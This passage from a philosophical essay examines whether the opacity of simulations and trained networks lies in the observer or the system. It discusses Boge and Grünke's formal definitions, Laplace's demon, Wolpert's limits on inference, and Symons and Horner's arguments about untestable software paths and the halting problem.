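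This is a problem for Alvarado's first premise if he means that the observer's limits play no part in producing the opacity, because they nearly always play some part. A weaker version of the premise avoids this problem. It says that facts about a process explain why it is opaque to someone who doesn't find other processes opaque.

Opacity, as Beisbart defines it, is also less intrinsic to the object than fragility is. A glass does not become more fragile when the people around it become clumsier. But if universities made the average scientist much more capable, simulations would become less opaque by his definition, even if no program changed. In this respect opacity is more like a key's power to open a front door, which a locksmith can take away by changing the lock. Beisbart could avoid this by fixing the standard at, for instance, the abilities of the average scientist in 2021, though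 the choice of year would be arbitrary.

The disposition also has more than one property behind it. Beisbart distinguishes three levels at which someone might explain the outcome of a climate simulation: the electronics of the computer, the calculations it carries out, and the states of the modelled climate. Nobody can reason at the level of the calculations because there are too many of them. Their number alone doesn't prevent someone from reasoning about the modelled climate, but the obstacle there is that nobody can solve the model's equations analytically. Beisbart says the simulation would no longer be opaque to someone who could reason reliably about changes at any one of the levels.

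His account also raises the question of whether the computer belongs to the observer or to the system. A climate scientist can answer a question about a neighbouring case by changing the program and running it again. Beisbart reports that a low-resolution version of HadCM3 took about 4 hours of processor time for each simulated month on one type of processor, so a run from 1990 to 2100 would take 5,280 hours, or 220 days. If the computer belongs to the system, the scientist cannot answer the question herself and has to wait for the system's output. If it belongs to the observer, the observer can answer the question, though slowly, and a faster machine would make the model less opaque. Beisbart mentions the view that humans together with their machines may now be the relevant knowers, but leaves the question open.

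### Whether every obstacle is a limit of the knower

A determined critic can still attribute every obstacle to the observer. When a person cannot follow a process, the critic can say that the person is too slow, cannot hold enough in mind, or lacks the right concepts. If a calculation has more steps than anyone could count, the critic can say that the inability to count them is a human limit. The critic can give the same kind of explanation for anything that people fail to know.

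A defender of system-based opacity can also redescribe an observer's limits as facts about the system. "She cannot count that far" becomes "there are too many steps to count", which describes the same situation. Since each side can redescribe every case, redescription cannot settle the dispute. One has to compare the effect of changing the observer with the effect of changing the system.

Suppose a computer can fill in a complete table of a program's answers for 40 yes-or-no inputs in a day. Each extra input doubles the length of the table. A computer a thousand times as fast would manage about 50 inputs in a day, and one a million times as fast about 60. A designer who removed ten inputs from the program would help the first computer about as much as the thousandfold increase in speed. It is still true that the observer is too slow for a program with 100 inputs, but making her faster is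 a very poor way of dealing with the problem. This gives a rough sense in which opacity can be more or less system-based: the less any given improvement in the observer achieves, the more reason there is to put the source in the system. (It applies only to an observer who has found no pattern and relies on the complete table.)

An observer cannot close some gaps in her knowledge with more speed or memory. For example, suppose a program reads two digits, prints their sum and keeps no record of what it read. If it prints 7, the digits could be any of eight ordered pairs, from 0 and 7 to 7 and 0, and even the most capable observer could not work out which from the output. The critic will reply that she lacks access to the inputs, which is right, since someone who watched the digits go in would know the pair. Better access would therefore remove the opacity, while greater ability would not, so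 Alvarado's second premise needs to specify which limits it covers.

Symons and Horner (2016), in *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents*, respond to the critic more systematically. They separate what humans cannot do from what no finite agent could do by defining a "post-human agent", a finite agent with no distinctively human weaknesses. It faces only the limits of mathematics and standard statistical theory, the speed of light, and the finite lifetime of its universe. If even this agent cannot do something, human slowness is not the reason.

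Symons and Horner argue that a large program has too many possible routes for anyone to test them all. To the objection that a fully automatic system of tests would not have to wait for people, they reply that it would still have to collect its results in one place, and that signals cannot travel faster than light. Their method is good whether or not their result holds. They remove the human limits one at a time and check whether the opacity disappears too.

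The critic can say that being finite is also a limit of the knower. It is, but every observer that will ever exist shares that limit, so it cannot explain why one process is opaque to them and another is clear. The explanation has to mention a difference between the processes. Similarly, it is true that a ship sank because of gravity, but this explains very little, since gravity acts equally on the ships that stay afloat.

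For finite observers, then, the redescription is still possible but mostly pointless. It would be entirely pointless only if an observer with every kind of access and unlimited speed still failed. Symons and Horner mention one result of this general type, Turing's proof that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. More speed would not help an observer who follows a general method. But people can prove that many individual programs stop, or that they never do, so the result does not show that any particular program is opaque.

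### What the model is for

In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif argues that opacity depends on what a model is for, as well as on observers and systems. He takes essential opacity to be a condition of particular observers in particular circumstances, and denies that it is firmly grounded in the process. It is essential only to the extent that those observers have no realistic way around the constraints they face. He says that a model works for someone, by making a phenomenon intelligible to them, so its computational properties can only partly determine whether it is transparent.

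Greif distinguishes complexity, which may make it impossible to follow how a program's parts interact, from a second problem he calls universality. Computers can model almost anything with the same few basic operations, so examining those operations reveals very little about what a program represents. He compares the parts of an ordinary scientific model to brush strokes in a painting, some of which may depict something individually. He compares the parts of a computer model to letters, which mean nothing until they form words.

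The small network worked out by hand earlier illustrates this. It outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The inputs could be the switches at either end of a staircase, with the output showing whether the light is on, or the votes of two judges, with the output showing whether they disagree. A reader could check every weight and recognise the rule without learning whether the network is about switches or judges. To find out, the reader needs information from outside the network, such as a label on the inputs. Complexity cannot be the cause of this opacity, because the whole network fits in three lines.

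Greif shows the effect of purpose by comparing two approaches with closely related network designs. Engineers build deep neural networks mainly to classify and predict, and do not usually intend the parts to resemble anything in nature. Researchers in Predictive Processing use networks to model the brain as a system that continually predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors. They propose that parts of the network correspond to processes in the brain, so a reader can interpret the parts by referring to those processes. Greif concludes that Predictive Processing networks can be made intelligible in a way that deep neural networks often cannot.

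The contrast is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem. Greif does not measure whether people understand one sort of network better, and a correspondence that researchers propose may not exist. A purpose also has much of its effect through design. Modellers who want a network to resemble the brain choose an architecture for that purpose, and the architecture is a property of the system.

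It seems better to say that the purpose determines the question, and that the system and the observer then determine how hard it is to answer. Beisbart has a good reason to hold the purpose fixed. If relevance depended entirely on a person's interests, a process could stop being opaque to her because she no longer cared how it worked. He therefore ties relevance to the main purpose of a simulation, which is to find out what happens in the model, and asks whether scientists can understand why that outcome arose. When everyone asks the same question, computational properties matter a great deal, and two programs that do the same job can differ widely in how hard they are to understand.

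### Three separate claims

Someone who says that opacity is built into a system may mean that it comes from the system itself, that no human can overcome it, or that no observer at all can overcome it. These claims need quite different support, but writers often move from one to another without noticing.

People can sometimes overcome an opacity whose source is in the system. The machine that keeps three digits is an example, and so is Greif's universality, where a label or a good visualisation may be enough. People can also be unable to overcome an obstacle that has little to do with the particular system. Nobody can keep a million numbers in mind at once, whatever the numbers are for, but a being with a larger memory might do it easily. If no observer can overcome an opacity, then no human can, but it doesn't follow from human inability that every other observer would fail too.

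One can test whether the source of the opacity is in the system by keeping the observer fixed, changing the system, and seeing whether the opacity changes. This is often possible in practice, for instance by giving the same programmers a tidy and an untidy version of one program. Showing that no human can overcome the opacity requires establishing a limit on what people could do with any tools they might build, and repeated failure with present tools is weak evidence for such a limit. The claim about all observers needs an argument that covers every kind of observer, including ones very unlike humans, which experiments on people cannot supply.

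Herrera, Gama and colleagues (2026), in *From Apophatic Interpretability to Accountable Explainability*, call opacity in modern AI "a structural feature of complex models", and add that it can resist stable human understanding even when a system is deterministic and fully specified. Both claims may be true, but the claim about the source of opacity does not establish the one about human understanding, because a better method of analysis could overcome opacity even if it is structural.

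The phrase "in principle" causes a similar problem. According to *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, machine-learning systems will often be opaque in principle as well as in practice, because they form their own models of the patterns in their data. This could mean that no human could understand such a system, even with unlimited time and any tools, or that nothing could. The reason given does not establish either claim. It explains why a system's makers do not know its model when training ends, but it does not show that they could never work it out.

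## Whether an ideal observer could see through every system

Boge and Grünke ask whether anything is opaque to every possible observer. They imagine an observer without the usual human limits and consider what it would still fail to know. They first write Humphreys' two definitions of opacity in logical symbols, then add their own definition of fundamental opacity.

### Three definitions in symbols

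Let p be a process, X an observer, t a time, and i a piece of information about p. N(X, t) = n means that X has nature n at t, where a nature is a set of abilities and limits. K(X, i, t) means that X knows i at t, and R(i, X, t) means that i is relevant to X at t. ∀ means "for every", ∃ "there is at least one", ¬ "not", ∧ "and", → "if … then", and ↔ "exactly when".

Ordinary opacity, O, concerns one observer at one time:

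O(p, X, t) ↔ ∃i [N(X, t) = n ∧ ¬K(X, i, t) ∧ R(i, X, t)]

This is Humphreys' first definition: at t, X lacks at least one relevant piece of information about p.

Essential opacity, E, covers every time:

E(p, X) ↔ ∀t ∃i [N(X, t) = n → (¬K(X, i, t) ∧ R(i, X, t))]

In words, whenever X has the nature n, X lacks some relevant piece of information about p.

Fundamental opacity, F, covers every observer as well:

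F(p) ↔ ∀X ∀t ∃i [N(X, t) = n → (¬K(X, i, t) ∧ R(i, X, t))]

In words, every observer lacks some relevant piece at every time, whatever the observer's nature.

A system is essentially opaque to an observer if it is opaque to that observer at every time, and fundamentally opaque if it is essentially opaque to every observer. If a programmer could never find out how a program rounds its numbers, but a cleverer colleague could learn everything relevant about it, the program is essentially opaque to the programmer but not fundamentally opaque.

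Boge and Grünke point out that X's nature makes no real difference in the formula for O. In the formula for E, including it means that X can escape by changing her nature, for instance by adding a computer to her brain. They considered tying X's nature to everything X could possibly become, but rejected this because E would then amount to the claim that X cannot know something if X cannot know it. In the formula for F, n has to stand for any nature at all, because F would cover only humans if n stood only for human nature.

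Humphreys defined essential opacity by what X *cannot* know, whereas these formulas cover only what X never *does* know. Boge and Grünke justify the change by noting that whatever is impossible never happens, but many possible things never happen either. Suppose a machine generates a ten-line program at random, runs it once, and deletes it before anyone looks. Any programmer could have understood it in a few minutes, but because nobody ever did, it counts as fundamentally opaque under the formula. It seems best to restore "could", so that F means no observer could ever know everything relevant about p.

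### A different missing piece for each observer

The order of the quantifiers in Boge and Grünke's formula also matters. "For every observer, there is a missing piece" is weaker than "there is a piece that every observer is missing", just as "everyone in the room has a mother" is weaker than "someone is the mother of everyone in the room". The formula uses the weaker order, so a process can be fundamentally opaque even if each fact about it is one that some observer could know.

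The same is true of times. Suppose a program has ten relevant facts and X can remember only nine at a time. She can learn each fact at some point, but she always lacks at least one, so the program is essentially opaque to her.

The weaker condition is harder to meet across observers than it looks, because observers can talk to each other. If one person knows everything except how a program rounds, and another knows everything except how it sorts, each can learn the missing piece from the other in a short conversation. When there are finitely many pieces and each could be known by someone, F holds only if something stops any one observer from collecting them all.

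In his 2022 dissertation, *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science*, which contains a revised version of the joint paper, Grünke uses this difference to describe teams. In a good collaboration, each piece of information that justifies a result is known to some expert who can explain it to the others, but no single expert needs to know every piece. Grünke does not believe that anyone at CERN fully understands all the complex simulations for the Large Hadron Collider.

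### The argument from Laplace's demon

In an 1814 essay, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every object, and could calculate without limit. Nothing in the past or future would be uncertain to it. Writers now call this being Laplace's demon.

Boge and Grünke need a more modest demon. Theirs can find out the conditions under which an algorithm runs, compute vastly faster than any human, and analyse in detail the errors that hardware and software introduce. Their argument goes roughly like this:

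1. Written rules determine every step of a computer simulation or a learning algorithm, so both are algorithmically transparent.
2. The demon could follow all of these steps, even in a hundred million lines of compiled code.
3. An observer who can follow every step can work out how the process leads from input to output.
4. The process is therefore not opaque to the demon, and so it is not fundamentally opaque.

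One demon is enough to refute F, because F is a claim about all observers. Boge and Grünke conclude that the opacity of simulations is *contingent*, meaning that it depends on the nature of the observer. They say the same of the opacity that arises when a network adjusts its own weights, since a demon that knew the training data and the starting weights could recompute every adjustment.

They also conclude that humans may be able to overcome contingent opacity to some extent, if humans differ from the demon only in degree. Citing the philosopher Donald Gillies, they describe the demon as an extrapolation of human abilities, and note that Laplace thought astronomy gave a feeble idea of such an intelligence.

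People differ from the demon only in degree, but that alone doesn't justify optimism, because the difference may be enormous. A person who counts to a hundred differs only in degree from one who counts to 2¹⁰⁰, but nobody will ever count that far. Grünke's better reason for optimism is that people can take shortcuts. He treats the demon's computing power as very helpful for making a process transparent, but not necessary. A person who knows the formula can give the sum of the first million odd numbers without doing a million additions.

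### Candidates for fundamental opacity

Boge and Grünke are not sure that any indisputable cases of fundamental opacity exist. Their candidate comes from Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum theory in which a particle has an exact position and velocity at all times. Citing the physicists Dürr, Goldstein and Zanghì, they report that no conceivable experiment could find an elementary particle's exact velocity.

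If this is right, better instruments and faster computers would make no difference. The example even meets the stronger condition, since every observer who relies on experiments lacks the same information. But it is not clear that every observer has to rely on experiments. In Bohmian mechanics, the positions of the particles and a mathematical object called the wave function together determine the velocities. An observer who knew both without experiments, as Laplace's demon knows the state of its world, could calculate the velocities. The velocities are fundamentally opaque only if no such observer is possible.

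The example also depends on a disputed theory. On the usual textbook account of quantum mechanics, a particle generally has no exact velocity to know. In any case, the example has little to do with computer programs. Nobody needs to know the exact velocity of an electron in the processor to understand why a climate model gave a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres.

Boge and Grünke's other candidate, which they call model-opacity, is more speculative. A neural network might pick out a new kind of event in data from a particle collider without giving physicists any theory of what causes it. They compare this to a discovery about the light that hydrogen emits. In 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula that fits the wavelengths of some of its spectral lines:

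wavelength = 364.6 × m² / (m² − 4) nanometres, for m = 3, 4, 5, …

For m = 3 this gives about 656 nanometres, a red line. Anyone can follow the calculation, but it does not explain why hydrogen emits light at these wavelengths. Early quantum theory provided the first explanation almost thirty years later. Boge and Grünke know of no algorithm that leads from such a pattern to the theory behind it, so the demon's speed might not help it find the theory.

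This is a real obstacle to understanding hydrogen or particle collisions, but not to understanding the system itself. A physicist could know exactly how a network picks out certain events and still have no theory of those events. Boge and Grünke also accept, following the philosopher Kyle Stanford, that one can imagine creatures able to think of every possible explanation, which would make model-opacity contingent too. But they think it equally possible that no such creatures could exist.

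### Following every step without understanding

The weakest step in the demon argument is the one from following a process to understanding it. Kaminski and colleagues' distinction between executing an algorithm and understanding it counts against this step, as does Beisbart's example of Susan.

Boge and Grünke's reply, that having every step would give the demon an excellent basis for understanding, relies on a comparison with equations and their solutions. Grünke illustrates it with a damped oscillator, such as a weight on a spring that moves against friction:

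x″ = −ω²x − 2γx′

Here x is the weight's distance from its resting position, x′ its velocity, and x″ its acceleration. ω is larger for a stiffer spring, and γ is larger for stronger friction. Someone who looks at the equation can get a rough idea of what the weight will do, but someone who has the solutions sees at once that there are three possibilities. If γ is less than ω, the weight swings back and forth by smaller and smaller amounts. If γ is greater than ω, it creeps back without swinging. If they are equal, it returns as quickly as it can without swinging.

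Solutions help in this example, but the demon does not get them by following a program. The solutions are formulas that cover all values of γ and ω, while a run gives numbers for only one pair. Suppose that ω is 1, γ is 0.999, and the weight starts at rest away from its resting position. Since γ is less than ω, the weight must swing. But it first passes the resting position after about 69 units of time, and then overshoots by less than 10⁻³⁰ of its starting distance. A demon that followed the run for 50 units of time would see no swing. It could follow many more runs, for longer, and come to suspect that the behaviour changes when γ equals ω. To know that the behaviour changes exactly there for every spring, the demon would have to reason about the equation.

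Whether the demon would understand the process depends on what sort of being it is. If it is only a very fast calculator, it may not understand anything. If it is also highly intelligent, it probably would understand the process, but largely because of its intelligence, and the fact that written rules determine each step would matter less than the argument implies. Grünke is more cautious here in the dissertation than in the preprint, writing that the demon would *likely* be able to comprehend the algorithm.

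Boge and Grünke can still reasonably answer that an observer who has every step, and unlimited time to think about them, is missing very little. Anyone who claims the process would remain opaque to this observer ought to name a relevant fact that the observer could not work out.

### General truths that no run reveals

A general truth about a process is the most promising example of such a fact. Suppose a program reads a whole number n and adds up the first n odd numbers. For n = 1, 2, 3 and 4 it gives

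1
1 + 3 = 4
1 + 3 + 5 = 9
1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16

The output seems to be n² every time. The demon could confirm this for the first billion billion values of n, but an exception might still come later. A short argument rules that out, since going from n² to (n + 1)² means adding 2n + 1, which is the next odd number on the list.

The program squares its input, which is surely a relevant fact about it. An observer who had followed a billion billion runs without noticing this would lack functional transparency. A proof supplies that transparency. A schoolchild could find the proof, and no amount of extra speed in running the program would replace it.

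The demon may not always be able to find a proof when it needs one. It could search through all the proofs in a formal system, starting with the shortest, and would eventually find a proof if one existed. But there may be none, and because the halting problem is undecidable, no single method can answer every question of this kind about every program. An observer who could complete infinitely many runs would not need a proof, but even an ideal observer cannot do this, because no computation completes infinitely many steps.

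The demon argument doesn't establish that an ideal observer would know everything relevant about every conceivable algorithm. But Boge and Grünke had a narrower class in mind, realistic programs that humans write, and the argument is much stronger there. A program that reads 100 yes-or-no inputs and always gives an answer has a finite table of answers, so an ideal observer could fill in the whole table and check any general claim about the answers against it. Boge and Grünke's modest demon might not be able to do this, because even at a billion billion rows a second, faster than any human, the 2¹⁰⁰ rows would take about 40,000 years.

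### An observer inside the world

The demon is an exception to F only if it is a possible observer, so it matters whether it could exist inside the world. In *Can Brazilian butterfly flaps destroy the universe?* (2020), the physicist Vastola considers the limits a physical demon would face. It would have to measure the world instead of just knowing its state. Its measurements would have limited precision, and in a chaotic system the small errors would soon ruin its predictions. A demon on Earth would need more than four years to measure anything directly in Alpha Centauri. Its memory and speed would also be finite, and Vastola cites an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd that simulating the universe since the big bang would take about 10¹²⁰ operations. He concludes that a physical demon would have to work much as scientists do, by building approximate models and testing them.

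These losses matter less for computer programs. To follow a run of a climate model, an observer needs the code, the inputs, a record of any hardware faults, and enough computing power. It does not need to know the state of the rest of the universe, so it can be part of the physical world as long as it is not part of the program.

The case is different when the observer is part of the process, because a prediction can then affect the outcome. Suppose 900 cars normally use a road each morning, and a website publishes a traffic forecast that keeps one driver away for every two cars it predicts. A forecast of 900 cars would be wrong because it would keep 450 drivers away, but a forecast of 600 would keep 300 away and be correct. A prediction can therefore be correct even if it changes what it predicts. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, criticises an earlier writer for claiming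 that a prediction about a person cannot account for how learning it would affect that person.

Sometimes, though, no prediction would come true once made. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even in a world of classical physics, a predictor could not foresee all of its own future states. Wolpert proves a general result about predictors that are part of the world they predict.

A computer answers yes-or-no questions by switching a lamp on for "yes" or leaving it off for "no". At nine o'clock someone asks it, "Will the lamp be off at eleven?", and it answers at eleven. If it switches the lamp on, it has answered that the lamp is off, which is wrong. If it leaves the lamp off, it has answered that the lamp is on, which is also wrong. A faster computer would still fail, even if it were told at nine what the lamp will do.

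This may look like a trick that depends on asking the computer about itself. Wolpert shows that one can ask about the state of the world at a later time instead:

1. Let G be the set of all possible states of the world at eleven in which the lamp is on.
2. The laws of physics turn each of these states into some state at noon. Let H be the set of those noon states.
3. Ask the computer, "Will the world be outside H at noon?"
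4. If it answers "yes", the lamp is on, so the world is in G at eleven and in H at noon. The answer is wrong.
5. If it answers "no", the lamp is off, so the world is outside G at eleven and outside H at noon. The answer is wrong.

(The last step requires that the laws never turn two different states into the same later state, which is true of classical mechanics.)

Wolpert's general definition covers observation and memory as well as prediction. An *inference device* consists of a setup, which includes the question, and a yes-or-no answer, both determined by the history of the universe. The device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity could have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "Does the quantity have this value?" in every possible history with that setup. The definition is generous, since it counts answers that are correct by accident. No device can infer its own answer,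 because both "yes" and "no" would be incorrect answers to "Is this device's answer 'no'?"

Building a second demon for the questions the first cannot answer does not solve the problem, even with an overseer to pick the right demon for each question. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, explains that the demons and their overseer together make up one larger device, which has its own question that it cannot answer.

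Two separate devices cannot both infer each other. Suppose someone asks Bob, "Will Alice answer yes?" and asks Alice, "Will Bob answer no?" If both are right, Bob answers "yes" exactly when Alice does, and Alice answers "yes" exactly when Bob answers "no". Bob would then have to answer "yes" exactly when he answers "no". The proof assumes that any setup of one device is compatible with any setup of the other, so that someone can ask both questions at once. If the setups constrain each other, the devices may be able to infer each other.

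These results do not rely on chaos, quantum mechanics, the speed of light, or limits on computation. They would hold in a finite universe, and even for a device that could answer undecidable questions. But they assume that the device's setup and answers are events in the world it is asked about, so they would not apply to an observer outside that world. They also rule out only guaranteed correctness, so a computer that was right about everything except questions like those about the lamp would be an extremely good predictor without contradicting the theorem. Wolpert remarks that the limits are often irrelevant, since people usually want to predict particular things, and for any one quantity there is a device, at least as a mathematical object, that infers it.

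Every device fails on some question, though not necessarily the same one, and Boge and Grünke's formula allows for this. If the process is the history of the whole world and every fact about it counts as relevant, the world comes close to being fundamentally opaque to the observers inside it, although perhaps no single fact is unknowable to all of them.

Little about simulations follows from this. The observer misses only a fact about her own answer, or about something physically tied to it, and such facts rarely help explain why a climate model gave one figure instead of another. An engineer could also understand perfectly how the computer and its lamp work, and use that knowledge to explain why the computer cannot answer the question correctly.

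### Five observers in order of ability

The word "observer" has covered beings with very different powers. The table ranks five of them by how much they can compute.

| Observer | What the observer can do | What can still get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Lone expert | Read, test and reason about a system within one lifetime | Size, and parts that other people built |
| Team with tools | Share the work and use existing computers and methods | Cost, poor communication, and methods nobody has invented yet |
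| Observer limited to feasible computation | Carry out any computation whose cost grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size | Questions that only a much faster-growing search can answer |
| Ideal observer | Carry out any computation at any speed | Undecidable questions |
| Observer who can also answer undecidable questions | Settle, for example, whether any ordinary program will stop | Missing access, and Wolpert's limits if the observer is inside the world |

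Asking whether a program ever outputs 1 illustrates most of the table. If the program has two yes-or-no inputs, a lone expert can try all four cases by hand. If it has 30, a team with a computer can try all of the roughly one billion cases. If it has 100, no team could try every case, though an ideal observer could, and no known feasible method answers the question for all such programs. If the program accepts inputs of any length, the question becomes undecidable, and only the last observer in the table could answer it for every program.

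A method can be feasible in this sense and still be impractical. For a problem of size 100, 100³ steps is only a million, far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰. But a fixed power of an enormous number is still enormous. Vastola points out that calculating the future of a quantum universe would take a number of steps proportional to N³, where N is the number of dimensions of the mathematical space that contains its possible states. The method is efficient by this standard, and the calculation is impossible only because N is so large. Conversely, a team can easily search 2²⁰ cases, even though searches of that type soon become infeasible as the problem grows. The ranking describes how observers cope as problems get bigger, and it can fail for a single small problem.

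Even the last observer does not know everything, because Turing's argument also applies to programs that can consult this observer. No such program can decide, for every program of the same kind, whether it will stop.

The ranking also leaves out access and understanding. Someone who watched the inputs go into a program may know more about that run than an ideal observer who sees only the output. An expert who has noticed that a program squares its input understands it better than an observer that calculates quickly but has only stored the results.

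Boge and Grünke's argument makes it plausible that an ideal observer could understand realistic simulations and trained networks, but it does not show that an observer limited to feasible computation could. Even with better tools, people could probably become no more than this limited kind of observer. A demon that understood a climate model could try to explain it to them, but, as Vastola notes about his own demon, a human can use an answer only if it is intelligible and arrives within her lifetime.

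## Whether a large program can be fully checked

Programmers look for errors mostly by running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what it should produce. Each test shows only what happens on the path that run took through the program. Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, argue that even a modest program has far too many paths for anyone to test, and that no known method can replace testing them all. If they are right, nobody can know how many errors such a program contains or where they are. Even someone who understands roughly how it works would then have less justification for trusting its results.

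### Counting the paths

A branch is an instruction that sends a program one way if some condition holds and another way if it doesn't. Symons and Horner call each route through the branches a path, and the number of paths the program's path complexity. One two-way branch gives two paths. A second branch after it gives four, since each of the two paths divides again, and a third gives eight. They estimate that real software has about one two-way branch for every ten lines, so a program of 1,000 lines has 100 branches and

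2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰ paths.

A computer that checked a billion paths a second would need about 1.3 × 10²¹ seconds, which is about 4 × 10¹³ years, or some 3,000 times the age of the universe. Symons and Horner assume one path a second, because someone has to design each test and examine the result, and arrive at about 10¹³ lifetimes of the universe. Scientific programs are often 100 times as long as the one in this example.

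They estimate that the longest program anyone could test completely is about 300 lines, which they say has roughly 10⁸ paths. But 2³⁰ is about 10⁹, and testing that many paths at one a second would take 34 years, not the five to ten they mention. The error barely changes the limit, because testing a 270-line program would take only about four years. A computer a billion times as fast could test a program only 300 lines longer in the same time.

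The figure of 2¹⁰⁰ assumes that the program reaches every branch, whatever happened at the earlier ones. If it reaches each of the 100 branches only when all the earlier conditions were false, there are 101 paths. The figure also assumes that the branches are independent. If one branch tests whether x is above 10 and a later one tests whether the same x is above 5, no run can take "yes" at the first and "no" at the second, so there are three possible paths instead of four. Loops increase the number of paths, since a program can take a different route each time it goes around.

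The time estimate assumes that tests run one after another. Forty trillion computers, about 5,000 for every living person, could share the work and finish in a year. Symons and Horner estimate that collecting the results one by one, from an average distance of a metre, would still take around 10⁴ lifetimes of the universe. But the computers could combine their results in groups and pass on only whether any test had failed. Symons and Horner's point about size is stronger, because a program of a million lines has about 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰ paths and the known universe contains fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ particles to build computers from.

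Even testing every path through a program can miss errors. Suppose a program should square a number x but computes x + x instead. A test with x = 2 covers the program's only path and gives the correct answer, 4, but x = 3 gives 6 instead of 9.

### Sampling the errors

Symons and Horner deny that programmers can judge the errors in software by testing a random sample of its paths, as a factory judges its bolts by testing a few hundred. Standard statistical methods require the errors to follow the distribution of a random variable, which means roughly that their values have definite probabilities. In *Can we trust Big Data?*, Symons and Alvarado (2016) consider this a reasonable assumption about natural systems but not about programs, because nobody can rule out in advance that something non-random in a program's construction produced its errors. Symons and Horner add that anyone could attach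 code with such errors to a well-behaved program. A sample might then include only paths from the well-behaved part, and the tester would not notice.

An engineer who knows that a bridge can carry 10 and 20 tonnes can be fairly sure that it can carry 15, but a programmer who gets correct answers for inputs of 10 and 20 can't infer much about 15, because the program may have a branch that applies only to that input.

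But some conclusions don't depend on how the errors are distributed, because the tester can supply the randomness herself. Suppose that 1 per cent of all possible inputs lead to wrong answers, in any pattern whatever, and that she picks 500 inputs at random. The probability that all 500 tests pass is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007.

If they do all pass, she has good evidence that fewer than 1 per cent of the inputs fail. The number of paths makes no difference to this calculation. (Symons and Horner claim that the necessary sample grows exponentially with the number of paths. That may be true if she wants to know the whole pattern of errors, but not if she only wants to know how common they are.)

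Random tests are much less informative about rare errors. If exactly one of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely combinations of inputs fails, a billion random tests have about one chance in 10²¹ of finding it. An estimate of the failure rate based on random tests may also be wrong for the program's users, who don't choose their inputs at random. *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* (Symons and Horner, 2019) discusses "soak testing", in which engineers run a program for a long time and record its failures. Soak testing has the same weakness, because it provides evidence mainly about conditions like those the program has already met.

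Errors of this sort occur in real programs. Symons and Horner cite a 1997 study in which Hatton examined about 15 scientific programs, each at least 50,000 lines long, and found their results reliable to at most one significant digit. They also report that nbody6, a widely used program for simulating gravity, combined numbers of different precision in about 10,000 places, and that removing these combinations changed its results.

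### Testing one module at a time

Splitting the 1,000 lines into ten modules with ten branches each would reduce the number of tests from 2¹⁰⁰ to 10,240, because each module would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths. But Symons and Alvarado argue that interactions between the modules create further paths, which remain untested even if every module is reliable by itself. They also doubt that large programs grow according to an overall plan, with modules that fit together.

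A program can be wrong even if every module passes its own tests. For example, one module might calculate a length in metres and pass it to another that expects feet. Programmers can prevent this by writing down exactly what each module accepts and delivers, which is part of the clean division into components that Newman recommends. They can then check the modules separately, provided that each one always delivers what the next one accepts. Establishing that usually requires a proof, because most modules can receive far more inputs than anyone could test.

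### The halting problem

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. Crocker, a software engineer, writes in *Fetzer* (2019), a post to a mailing list on system safety, that he has heard several times that "the Halting Problem proves that you can't prove software is correct".

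Suppose that there were a program H that always answered correctly. A programmer could then use H to build another program, D, which takes the text of any program P as its input and works as follows:

1. D uses H to find out whether P would stop if P received its own text as input.
2. If H answers "yes", D goes into an endless loop.
3. If H answers "no", D stops.

When D is run on its own text, it runs forever if H reports that it will stop, and stops if H reports that it will run forever. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

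Rice's theorem extends this result to other questions about what programs compute. It covers any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. For instance, suppose that a program R could always tell whether a program squares its input. To find out whether a program P stops on input x, someone could write a program Q that takes a number n, runs P on x, and then outputs n². Q squares its input if P stops on x, and never outputs anything if P runs forever. R's answer about Q would therefore show whether P stops on x. Since this would work for every P and x, R would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A similar construction works for the other properties that the theorem covers. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a version of the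 theorem for the tools that programmers use to analyse and verify code.

Course notes from the University of Illinois sum up the theorem as "Any interesting, general program analysis is undecidable." The theorem rules out a single method that accepts any program, always finishes, and is always right. A method can still exist if it gives up on some programs or handles only a restricted language, such as one where every loop has a fixed number of repetitions. The theorem also doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, or whether the program stops within its first thousand steps, which anyone can check by running it.

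These theorems also don't prevent people from proving things about a particular program, though they don't guarantee that a proof exists. In *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, the blogger pron explains why a proof may not exist. Suppose a set of axioms could prove every true statement about whether programs stop, and no false ones. A computer could then list all the proofs until it reached the answer for any program. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So any set of axioms that proves no false statements about whether programs stop must leave the question unsettled for some programs. Those programs must run forever, because if a program stops, writing out its run proves that it does.

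Real computers also have finite memories, whereas Turing's argument concerns machines with unlimited memory. A computer with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states. If a program receives no new input and runs for more than 2ⁿ steps, some state must occur twice, and from then on the program repeats itself forever. An ideal observer could therefore always find out whether such a program stops. But a single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, so this method is useless to an observer limited to feasible computation.

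Symons and Horner go further than Turing and claim that nobody can completely verify software that has to do arithmetic, which includes nearly all scientific and business programs. A theorem of logic implies that the usual kind of axioms for arithmetic have infinitely many different models, meaning systems of objects that satisfy the axioms. Symons and Horner argue that a complete check must deal with each model in a separate step, and that infinitely many steps would take an infinite time. But a proof from the axioms holds in every model at once, just as a proof about triangles doesn't require anyone to measure each triangle. So their argument doesn't rule out a finite proof that such a program is correct.

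### Proofs that cover every path

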